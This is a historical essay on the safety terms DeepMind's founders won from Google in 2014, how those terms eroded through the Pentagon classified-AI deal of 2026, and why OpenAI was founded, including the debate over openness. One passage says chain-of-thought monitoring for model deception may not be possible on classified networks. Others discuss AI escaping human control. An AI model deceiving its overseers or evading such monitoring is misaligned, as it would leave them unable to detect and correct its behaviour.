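Some evidence supports the finance chief's version. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had co-written a leading AI textbook whose latest edition described several ways AI could have very bad consequences and cited Yudkowsky. So at least one senior person at Google knew the argument and thought it suitable for students. Page's views are harder to reconcile with that version. He thought it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and he and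 Musk quarrelled over this. Someone who held that view might still fear an accident, but would be unlikely to ask for an ethics board.

The negotiator's version fits the terms better. A company worried about AI in general would have had reason to put its own AI researchers under similar oversight, but the reported terms covered DeepMind. This version also explains how such a small company got its way. Google was mostly buying a group of scientists who were loyal to Hassabis and could leave, so accepting a board was part of what it took to hire them. Hodson makes a similar point about the years after the sale, when Google preferred letting these people work at arm's length to losing them to Facebook or Apple.

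An executive who thought AGI was a fantasy would have seen giving up control of it as no sacrifice. Page thought AGI was possible, so for him the agreement covered what might one day be Google's most valuable asset. He may have accepted it because he trusted Hassabis, or because he expected to be able to renegotiate long before AGI arrived. The two recollections are compatible to some extent, since leaders with a vague worry about AI would have found the demand less strange and given way more easily. But there is little sign that Google would have accepted such limits if it had not wanted Hassabis and his team. On this evidence, the builders got a concession that outside advocates could not have got, mainly because they had a company Google wanted to buy.

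### The leak and what commentators made of it

Google did not announce the board. The Information reported it in January 2014 along with news of the purchase, and Bosker confirmed it for the Huffington Post. A Google spokesman confirmed only the purchase. Legg told a LessWrong member who wanted to ask him about the board that DeepMind was not talking to the media. The board was the most striking public sign yet that AI developers feared their own technology, but the founders who had negotiated it did not take the opportunity to explain it.

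Others explained the board for them. Bosker connected it to Legg's warning about AI in his 2011 LessWrong interview, where he also said that humans would probably go extinct eventually. She wrote that the unusual term in the sale gave his warning "a dose of reality". A New York Times blog linked to the same interview, and The Economist also covered the story. A LessWrong member wrote in *Huffington Post article on DeepMind requested AI ethics* that they thought no publication of such standing had linked to the forum before.

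Much of the other coverage was about different dangers. *As artificial intelligence grows, so do ethical concerns* (2014), on the San Francisco newspaper site SFGate, discussed what people might use AI for, including drones that decide whom to kill. A blogger who shared the article had expected it to be about machines revolting, a fear he thought largely imaginary, and was pleased that it wasn't. Even the advocates did not always emphasize AGI. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute praised the board as a step towards addressing the risks of improving AI, but also warned about rapid job losses and mass surveillance.

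Some AI researchers were scornful. One told the technology site Re/code that the board smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that the field was "a hell of a long way from needing to worry" about the ethics of AI. Their reaction was similar to the mood of the panel in 2009, and it suggests that the purchase alone had not made the subject respectable among scientists.

Lin and Selinger, two philosophers who work on the ethics of technology, warned that companies often treat ethics as obeying the law, which is little help with a technology that the law hardly covers. They compared the board to the ethics committees that American hospitals had used for 30 years, in which doctors, lawyers, philosophers and theologians discuss procedures such as ending life support. An internal board can see confidential plans and influence management, but its members may fear for their jobs, while outsiders may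 know less but can speak more freely.

Lin and Selinger also asked whether Google had agreed to the board merely to appease DeepMind, knowing that it would make good "window-dressing". News reports said that DeepMind had "pushed" for the board and "insisted" on it, which they took to imply that Google was reluctant. A LessWrong commenter thought this read too much into the words, which might mean only that DeepMind had proposed the board. The negotiator's later account supports Lin and Selinger's reading. Still, the two said they were encouraged and hoped other technology leaders would follow.

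They had in mind something much weaker than the contract Hodson described. Lin told Re/code, in a remark reproduced in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, that an ethics board should merely raise issues that software designers might overlook. A board like that can be useful without any power, but one meant to keep AGI out of its owner's hands needs power. In 2014 nobody outside the two companies knew enough to tell which kind Google had agreed to.

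The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, told its supporters that the purchase and the "rumored" board were the big AI news of the month, and recommended Lin and Selinger's article as the best coverage. One LessWrong member thought that Legg, Tallinn and others had used the sale to take the conversation about Friendly AI to perhaps the highest level at Google. Another doubted that any agreement could hold against Google's "army of lawyers", and put more hope in the chance that Page or his co-founder Sergey Brin would become personally involved. *Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, argued that society should also do its own legal and ethical thinking instead of leaving it to a company.

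The leak brought early, wide attention to AI risk, as newspapers and magazines with millions of readers reported that an AI company had asked for protection against its own product. It does not seem to have had much lasting effect on public concern. Looking back in June 2015, Mizroch traced the renewed anxiety about AI to DeepMind's Atari program and listed Musk, Bill Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking as the prominent people voicing it. By then Suleyman, the founder who had pushed hardest for the board, was calling existential risk "a real distraction" from the core questions of ethics and safety. He may have been protecting his employer, or he may always have cared more about how people would use AI than about losing control of it.

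## What became of the terms, 2015 to 2026

Of the terms DeepMind's founders had won from Google, only the promise that the company would stay in London was clearly intact by 2026. The ethics and safety board had met once and then disappeared from public view, and Google was supplying AI to the US military for classified work.

### The board meets at SpaceX

The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters near Los Angeles, with Musk as host. According to a later account in the New York Times, Page, Brin and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, attended. The other guests included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to human survival. DeepMind's founders told them that the work was advancing and that they knew it carried serious risks. Suleyman talked about disinformation and lost jobs, and argued that Google would have to share its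 wealth with people whom AI put out of work. Schmidt and Page thought such worries were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

Nothing came of the discussion. The men who controlled DeepMind's budget did not share the founders' sense of danger. The board reportedly had control over a future AGI, but this gave it no power over anything developed sooner.

The choice of members was also a problem. Four months later Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, with Hoffman among its first donors, and some people trace that decision to this meeting. Nobody could oversee DeepMind's confidential plans while funding a competitor. Few people in 2015 both took AGI seriously and had the standing to argue with Google's founders, and some of them wanted their own laboratory.

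### Six years of talks

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet, and that several of its ventures would become separate businesses alongside Google. DeepMind's founders spent much of the next six years trying to get at least that much separation from Google.

One of their proposals was a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A majority would be five votes, so in a dispute between DeepMind and Alphabet, the side that won over two of the independents would prevail. Alphabet would have lost real control, since as the owner it could otherwise simply give orders. Much would have depended on who chose the independents.

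The founders also had a more ambitious plan, to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" that would serve the world rather than Alphabet's shareholders. To make Google take this seriously, they needed another source of money, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion. DeepMind lost £477 million (around $660 million) in 2019, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a 2021 article on the talks. At that rate, Hoffman's money would have lasted only about 18 months.

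In 2018 the two sides reportedly got as far as a term sheet, an outline of a deal that is usually not binding, with $15 billion of funding for DeepMind. That would have covered more than 20 years of losses at the 2019 rate, although the losses were still rising. Google seriously considered the idea for a time, if the report is right, but never turned the outline into a contract.

Google's one public experiment with outside oversight of its AI was an ethics council it created in spring 2019. The council was to have eight members and meet four times that year to discuss questions such as military work. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that Google cancelled it after barely more than a week because of controversy over several members. The episode may have made Google warier of giving outsiders a say in DeepMind.

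DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. Parmy Olson reported the news in the Wall Street Journal the next month. Her sources said the founders had suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a non-profit, arguing that a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. From then on, Olson wrote, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. She identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. She did not report what had become of the board that met at SpaceX. DeepMind's spokesperson said only that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

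Google's objection is understandable, since it would have kept funding DeepMind while giving up control of the results, and few companies would agree to that. The founders' argument was strongest if AGI really was coming, but that was also when Google had the most to lose by agreeing. Once DeepMind had shown what it could do, the limits Google had accepted in 2014 seemed to require it to give up far more.

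The founders' threat to leave with their scientists had also weakened, partly because DeepMind still needed the computing power that had drawn it to Google. By 2019 a breakaway company would have needed hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly for people and computers, and very few backers other than a technology giant could supply that.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, who ran both Google and Alphabet, and Hassabis told employees in *Google DeepMind* that the change would speed up progress and help to make more capable systems safely. Pichai now had one laboratory building the models for Google's products. The merger also widened what a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology would cover. Google could previously have kept such a ban and sold the armed forces other technology, but DeepMind's technology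 now included Gemini, the family of models at the centre of Google's AI business.

### From a ban to a balancing test

The best-known limit on Google's military work came from its employees, not from DeepMind's contract. In 2018 staff protested against Project Maven, under which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. They signed an open letter, several resigned, and management backed down (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google then published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. That year it also dropped its bid for a Pentagon contract worth $10 billion.

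These principles covered all of Google and were public, so employees and journalists could point out a breach. They were narrower than DeepMind's original ban because they left Google free to do other work for armed forces. DeepMind and its founders went further in 2018, signing a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

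By 2024 some DeepMind staff believed the original ban had stopped working. In May around 200 of them, roughly 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations. *TIME* broke the story, and *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts* retold it. The signatories worried that armed forces were already using DeepMind's technology in war. Google had been providing cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus.

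On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. An interviewer later reminded him of the promise Google had made when it bought DeepMind, and asked whether he had compromised in order to build AGI. He said he didn't think so. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted any longer that democratic values would win, so the company needed to work with governments. He also said that its principles hadn't changed, since the fundamental one had always been that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

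The first half of that answer is a serious argument for changing the rule. Someone who thought in 2014 that an AI company should stay out of defence could reasonably have changed their mind after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the second half is hard to accept, because Google had replaced a list of things it would not do with a promise to weigh each case, and the people who wanted the contract would do the weighing.

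Five months later, in July 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI each signed a Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of documents about this work, which the Intercept, a news site, obtained through a lawsuit. Many pages are heavily redacted, so the documents show the scope of the work better than the details.

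### The agreement of April 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models, including on the classified networks where it plans missions and selects targets. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI and xAI agreed to supply models for classified work.

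Google signed a deal with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed it, and Google told Bloomberg that it had amended its existing contract. On 1 May the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, named Google among eight companies whose AI it would deploy on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

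The agreement's existence is therefore well established, but its wording is less certain, because the only published version comes from one person who spoke to The Information. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) repeats the main terms. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

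If that account is accurate, the text mentions autonomous weapons but apparently gives Google no contractual right to stop a use that the Pentagon has decided is lawful and has appropriate oversight. The phrase "should not" expresses an intention, and "appropriate" doesn't specify how much oversight is required.

Google told Reuters that it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. It called the arrangement a responsible way to support national security. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) carried a statement in which Google added that it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies doing such work. The Pentagon has said that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human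 involvement. These assurances may be sincere, but DeepMind's founders had wanted safeguards that would hold even if they were not.

The deal also bears on the danger of AI escaping human control. Developers look for signs of deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind over the deal, says Google's staff probably can't do this on a classified network, which is cut off from commercial systems. The armed forces would have to do their own monitoring, and he doubts they have people trained to do it. He is guessing about how Google delivers the model, and the military could develop the expertise, but if he is right, Google can't easily apply its own safety procedures to the AI it has supplied.

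### Staff protest and Turner's resignation

Turner spent three months trying to prevent the agreement, and his account is the most detailed from inside DeepMind. He began in late January 2026, after federal agents had killed at least two people and he had learned that Google sold services to their department. He soon turned to the military negotiations. He decided that Pichai would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but might care if one irreplaceable person did. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons.

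In February Turner organised a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic limits, and about 250 people in Google's AI research divisions signed. In March Dean joined other AI researchers in a court brief supporting Anthropic. That month The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 and its researchers were now siding with Anthropic.

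Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for Google to offer the Pentagon instead. It would have required human control over each use of force and prohibited the use of AI to build profiles of people who were not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would have advised on contracts. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but all AI employees would have learned of this in a yearly report. Turner discussed the idea with Dean, and on 1 April he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they never evaluated it. He signed a last letter to Pichai with more than 600 colleagues, learned of the deal from a group chat, and left the company.

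Turner leaves out most of what people told him in private and warns that readers cannot check his descriptions of it. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks a threat would have put something binding in the contract, but Dean may have tried and failed. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* supports the broad outline of Turner's account. It also describes managers who had insisted that Google would not give in, though its source was a single DeepMind researcher, who may have been Turner himself.

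Others also protested. In May, DeepMind's British staff were trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). In June a Google director resigned, and the headline of Collins (2026), *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, comes from the director's verdict on the company. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Biddle (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to what Google was already doing, whereas many AI researchers have quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

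Google did not reverse course this time, though it had in 2018. Nolan judged in May that employees' leverage looked limited. Refusing had become riskier, since the Pentagon had just shown by its treatment of Anthropic what it might do to a company that said no. Rivals had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would not have kept AI out of classified work. Turner thinks, however, that it might have encouraged the whole industry to resist.

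### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis now thinks his original demands were a mistake, and he has described the change in his approach as growing up. He told Mallaby that the founders had wanted to make safety "trustless", meaning it would not depend on trusting Google. He now thinks this is very hard to do. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said. He thinks a board would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis, and a safety charter written years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. He decided instead to earn the trust of Google's leaders so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up.

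Hassabis's doubts about boards fit what happened at SpaceX, where a group of eminent people listened politely and changed nothing. His point about charters is also reasonable, since nobody in 2014 could foresee what a language model would be or how an army might want to use one. But his alternative has weaknesses too. Turner objects that a person who takes part in the company's decisions would face the same crisis as a board, with shares in the company and friendships with colleagues as further reasons to give way. Hassabis also came to recommend this alternative after Google had turned down the other options, when he had to cooperate if he wanted to stay.

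The Pentagon agreement looks like a test of Hassabis's approach, and Turner treats it as one. Turner thinks that if Hassabis had useful influence inside Google, he would have won at least one binding limit. But Hassabis had helped to remove the weapons prohibition a year earlier and had publicly defended working with governments, so he may not have wanted to block the deal. As Turner concedes, his influence could also have prevented something worse. Such a success would normally stay private, so it is hard for anyone outside Google to assess the approach.

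On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has the title of senior vice president, reports to Pichai, and oversees the Gemini models and frontier research. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on AGI, which he told staff he felt was "close at hand". He would work with Pichai on strategic questions about AGI and advise the laboratory's leaders. Neither man mentioned any power to stop a release or refuse a contract.

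Outsiders saw less flattering reasons for the change. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Google's next flagship model was months late and that several leading researchers had gone to competitors. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported that some DeepMind employees thought the change further reduced the laboratory's influence within Google, and pointed to Kavukcuoglu's lesser title. The same day, Dean announced that he was leaving to found a company with three colleagues. He told the New York Times that outside a public company they could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

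Hassabis may still be influential. Pichai listens to him, he has more time for the questions that first worried him, and a few months are too short to judge the new role. But he had argued that trust and a part in decisions would work better than formal powers, and his position now gives him less authority over what the laboratory builds. The founders had wanted a contract partly because it would outlast the people who signed it, whereas any trust Pichai has in Hassabis's judgement need not extend to Kavukcuoglu or whoever comes next.

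### Whether outside enforcement would have helped

Turner and others draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They think the terms failed because they relied on Google's goodwill, and nobody outside the company could make it comply. Much of the evidence supports this. The contract was secret, so employees and the public could not object when Google departed from it. Most of the people who might have enforced it worked for one of the two companies. The public principles of 2018 did better, lasting more than six years, and for much of that time Google had reason to fear its employees' reaction if it broke them. But Google could still rewrite the principles without anyone's permission.

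An outside enforcer would have needed legal rights, enough information to use them and no competing interest. Musk and Hoffman soon had competing interests. The members of Google's 2019 council never got to use whatever rights they had. A regulator might have met all three conditions, but it would have had little reason to stop military work that its own government wanted. Judging by the talks, Google would probably have refused any private arrangement strong enough to work, at least after 2018. The founders had their best chance in 2014, before the sale, when they could still walk away.

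Anthropic's refusal also complicates the argument. Its leaders accepted a serious commercial risk to keep two restrictions, although no outside body forced them to. This shows that the people in charge can hold to a commitment if they care about it enough. It gives some support to Hassabis's emphasis on people over structures, though at Google keeping the commitment depended on Pichai.

Some of what the founders wanted survived. DeepMind is still in London. It kept a team working on AGI safety, with Legg as chief AGI scientist, and it publishes a Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it should do if it finds them. Google can change or override all of this, but the procedures still have some effect. In February 2026, two months before it signed the Pentagon agreement, Google withdrew from a $100 million military contest to build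 voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had been selected. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but internal records that journalists saw show that the decision followed an ethics review.

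## Why OpenAI was founded and whether its structure held

OpenAI's founders also feared what Google might do with AGI. In December 2015 they started a rival laboratory rather than trying to bind Google with a contract, and they put a non-profit in charge so that no shareholders would have a claim on what the laboratory built. Emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit show their reasoning. DeepMind's founders have published nothing comparable about their own early plans.

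### How Musk and Altman came to worry

Musk's concern about AI goes back to 2012, when he showed Hassabis around SpaceX and told him that a colony on Mars would give humanity a refuge from threats on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work only if AI did not follow the colonists there, according to Business Insider's retelling of a New York Times story. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, writes in *The control key* (2023) that Musk said nothing for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right. Musk put $5 million into DeepMind so that he could monitor its work.

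A few weeks later Musk told Larry Page about DeepMind. Musk often stayed at Page's house, and in their late-night talks he kept raising the dangers of AI, which Page dismissed. According to Isaacson, they argued heatedly at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Fortune (2023) reports that soon afterwards Musk urged Hassabis not to sell to Google, telling him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Musk and Page's friendship ended when Musk recruited Sutskever from Google for OpenAI.

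In court in April 2026, Musk said that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Fortune (2026) reports that he dated this conversation to 2015, not 2013. If they quarrelled at a party for his birthday (28 June) in 2015, he had already agreed to help start the laboratory. If they quarrelled in 2013, he waited two years, though he tried to buy DeepMind in the meantime. The quarrel explains why Musk distrusted Google, but OpenAI began when it did because of Altman.

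Altman, who proposed OpenAI, seems to have come to the same worry largely through reading and through outside advocates who already held it. In early 2015 he published two blog posts, which a LessWrong member later copied in full in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject, and thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts, along with Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI.

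In the first post Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but unlikely to kill everyone. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often optimise the measure they are given in ways nobody predicted. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, a very capable system might wipe people out without any ill will. He thought progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", and found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away.

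Altman's second post called on governments to regulate AI. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, the law might require developers to work on computers cut off from any network and to have a person approve each round of self-improvement. Altman doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, but he thought they were worth trying. He also wanted governments to fund a lot of safety research.

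These posts are good evidence of what Altman believed, since he had no laboratory to defend or promote when he wrote them. He was more flippant at a conference that June, saying that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). He also said that if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety.

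### The argument in the emails

On the evening of 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to say he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Internal Tech Emails, in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, reproduces the message from the court record. Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation", and on 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. Put together, the two emails make an argument with five premises:

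1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI.
2. Since somebody will build it anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do so first.
3. A new group could manage this, because many of the 50 or so best researchers would join.
4. A non-profit could hold the technology on behalf of the world, while its researchers earned the kind of money they might make at a start-up.
5. The safest future is one in which AI is widely distributed and gives power to individuals.

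Altman wanted to begin with seven to ten people. He proposed a governing board of five: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and himself. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which he hoped would reduce conflicts of interest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk answered, "Agree on all".

Altman's blog posts were mostly about AI escaping human control, but the plan in his emails mainly addressed the danger of a few people using AI to seize power. Keeping AGI away from Google and spreading it widely would stop one company from dominating everyone. Neither step would make an AGI do what its developers intended, and apart from the line about safety, Altman's emails left that problem to the researchers. The plan was also in tension with its aim of spreading power, because five wealthy men would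 decide how to use the technology when it was unclear what was "for the good of the world".

Musk agreed to the plan for OpenAI in June 2015, so when he hosted a meeting of DeepMind's oversight board at SpaceX that August, he had already agreed to help govern a competitor. These dates also count against the story, told by some people, that the meeting prompted OpenAI's founding. The meeting may have made him more determined, since he did not promise serious money until November.

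### The announcement of December 2015

By November the founders were drafting their public statement. Brockman wanted it to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire, while Musk wanted it to win over the general public. Musk also thought the planned figure of $100 million would make them sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He eventually gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

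The statement that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December was much milder than Altman's blog posts. Its only reference to danger is half a sentence about how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". It does not mention extinction, loss of control or Google, or argue that AI is unstoppable. The reason it gives for OpenAI to exist is that when human-level AI comes within reach, the world will need a leading research institution that puts a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

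The tone most likely changed because of the audience. Musk wrote three days before the launch that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, and few of the people he had in mind wanted to hear that their work might end the world. The field's main technical conference was meeting in Montreal that week. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) described researchers there who were beginning to think about the long term and a symposium on ethics, but reported nothing in the technical sessions that would make anyone fear for humanity's survival. Unlike an outside advocate, a laboratory that wanted to recruit these people had a reason to play down the danger that had led its founders to start it.

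OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the announcement, probably within a week of publishing it. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the text on the day it appeared, and in her copy AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website today the sentence ends "as possible". A blogger was already quoting the shorter version on 17 December 2015, so OpenAI made the change before it became a commercial company, perhaps only because the original was clumsy.

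OpenAI discussed the danger more fully in *The OpenAI Mission*. In it, Brockman compared AGI to an extremely effective company, which can do great good or great harm depending on its goals and on who keeps it in check. The risks he listed were an operator specifying the system's goals badly, malicious people taking over a working system, and an economy growing out of control without improving anyone's life.

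### Whether a rival to Google made sense

Altman gives no argument in his emails for the claim that nobody can stop AI. The claim resembles Bostrom's view in 2003 that somebody would build superintelligence if it was possible, and over a long enough period it may well be right. But people may be able to slow or regulate a technology that they can't stop forever, and Altman had argued for doing so a few months earlier. In his May email he promised that the project would support all regulation. In June he suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, because he expected more people to support it then. He may have been right about that, but he chose to found a laboratory before pressing governments to act, and every new laboratory employs more people who would lose from a halt.

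The distrust of Google has proved more justified. Google's leaders were unwilling to give up control of DeepMind, and the limits DeepMind's founders had negotiated mostly failed. But Musk also feared DeepMind itself. In February 2016 he wrote to Brockman that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of having a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. This was a harsh judgement of Hassabis, who had first warned Musk about AI and had demanded a board to restrain Google. Nobody in the published emails suggests helping DeepMind enforce its terms, though Musk was better placed than almost anyone to do so.

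Founding OpenAI also left DeepMind in operation. If Google was going to build AGI carelessly, OpenAI could prevent this only by building it first or by staying close enough to Google to act as a counterweight, and either way it would have to move fast.

Altman was right that good researchers would come. Just before the launch he heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after. This was still below market pay. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of the team, about $1.25 million a year. Idealism was less useful for getting computing power. At the end of 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at 0% unless its resources changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI raised that money and released ChatGPT four years later, while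 Google was still holding back its own chatbots. So a newcomer could compete with Google, as Altman had hoped, but it needed far more money than the non-profit had raised from donors.

### Openness as a safeguard

The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman at the launch and asked whether publishing OpenAI's work would help a "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman compared AI systems to people, most of whom are good and can together contain the bad ones. He thought many AI systems would be more likely to stop an occasional villain than a single, enormously powerful system, which nothing could counteract if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. He said anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

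Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogged about AI risk, attacked this reasoning six days after the announcement in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought Musk and Altman were worrying about the wrong kind of AI developer. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to win. Dr. Amoral will win any fair race because testing takes time, so the best hope is that the most talented researchers join Dr. Good and give him a lead. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can use them to switch on an AI while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

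Alexander's argument assumes that AI is hard to control and that it might go from the level of a cow to far beyond humans in about a month. He granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, many people will have AI systems of roughly equal power, and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense. But in that case he did not see why it would be so terrible for one company to lead, since rivals had eventually caught up with Microsoft and governments break up companies that grow too strong. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too quickly for the government to react, he argued, and then giving everyone the research would be reckless.

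So far AI has improved over years, and several companies have had systems of similar ability at the same time. This is closer to Alexander's gradual case and gives some support to Altman and Musk. It is weaker evidence about what will happen once AI systems do most of the research themselves, which is when Alexander and Bostrom expected the sudden jump. Alexander was also too confident that governments would contain a leading company, because a government may prefer to become its customer.

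Bostrom took up the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separated the "control problem" of making AI do what its designers intend from the "political problem" of getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good. He agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of AI, but argued that it makes the control problem harder. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be closer together, and none of them can pause without losing the lead. If making a finished AI safe takes six more months, a developer who is a year ahead can do that work and stay in front, but one who is a month ahead can't. The same applies if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

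Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Competition among humans did not protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet. Systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw. Even if the systems did balance one another, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which could only hope to ally themselves with the winning side. He pointed out that openness could even help a small group seize control. If computing power is plentiful and AGI needs only one last idea, publishing everything else gives a tiny team a better chance of finding that idea first.

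He expected openness to do more good than harm in the near term, and favoured letting outsiders see a laboratory's plans and contribute to its safety work. He also noted that openness helps a laboratory recruit talented young researchers, who prefer employers that let them publish and build their reputations.

OpenAI's founders had already conceded much of this in private. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded them a message from someone who thought open AI might increase the danger and linked to Alexander's essay. Sutskever replied within the hour that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes",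 and Musk answered "Yup".

A few weeks earlier Altman had told Levy that all of OpenAI's work would be available to everyone, so the founders' public and private positions differed. The difference was smaller than it looks, because Altman's June email had already left open what to publish. The founders also didn't keep their reservation secret for long. In March 2016 Brockman prepared a reply for Wired saying it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI later wrote on its website that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

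Sutskever's answer addresses Alexander's objection, since Dr. Amoral can't download what Dr. Good hasn't published. But it gives up the safeguard Altman described to Levy. If only OpenAI and a few rivals have the most capable systems, the public has no comparably powerful AI to contain a bad one. The public then has to rely on OpenAI's promise to share the benefits, and how reliable that promise is depends on who controls OpenAI.

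### From charity to company

The founders' first serious fight was over control. In the summer of 2017 Sutskever argued that AGI required fast enough computers and that these would take a lot of capital. Musk said that a non-profit had been right early on but might not be now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Musk wanted more than half the shares in the new company. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew.

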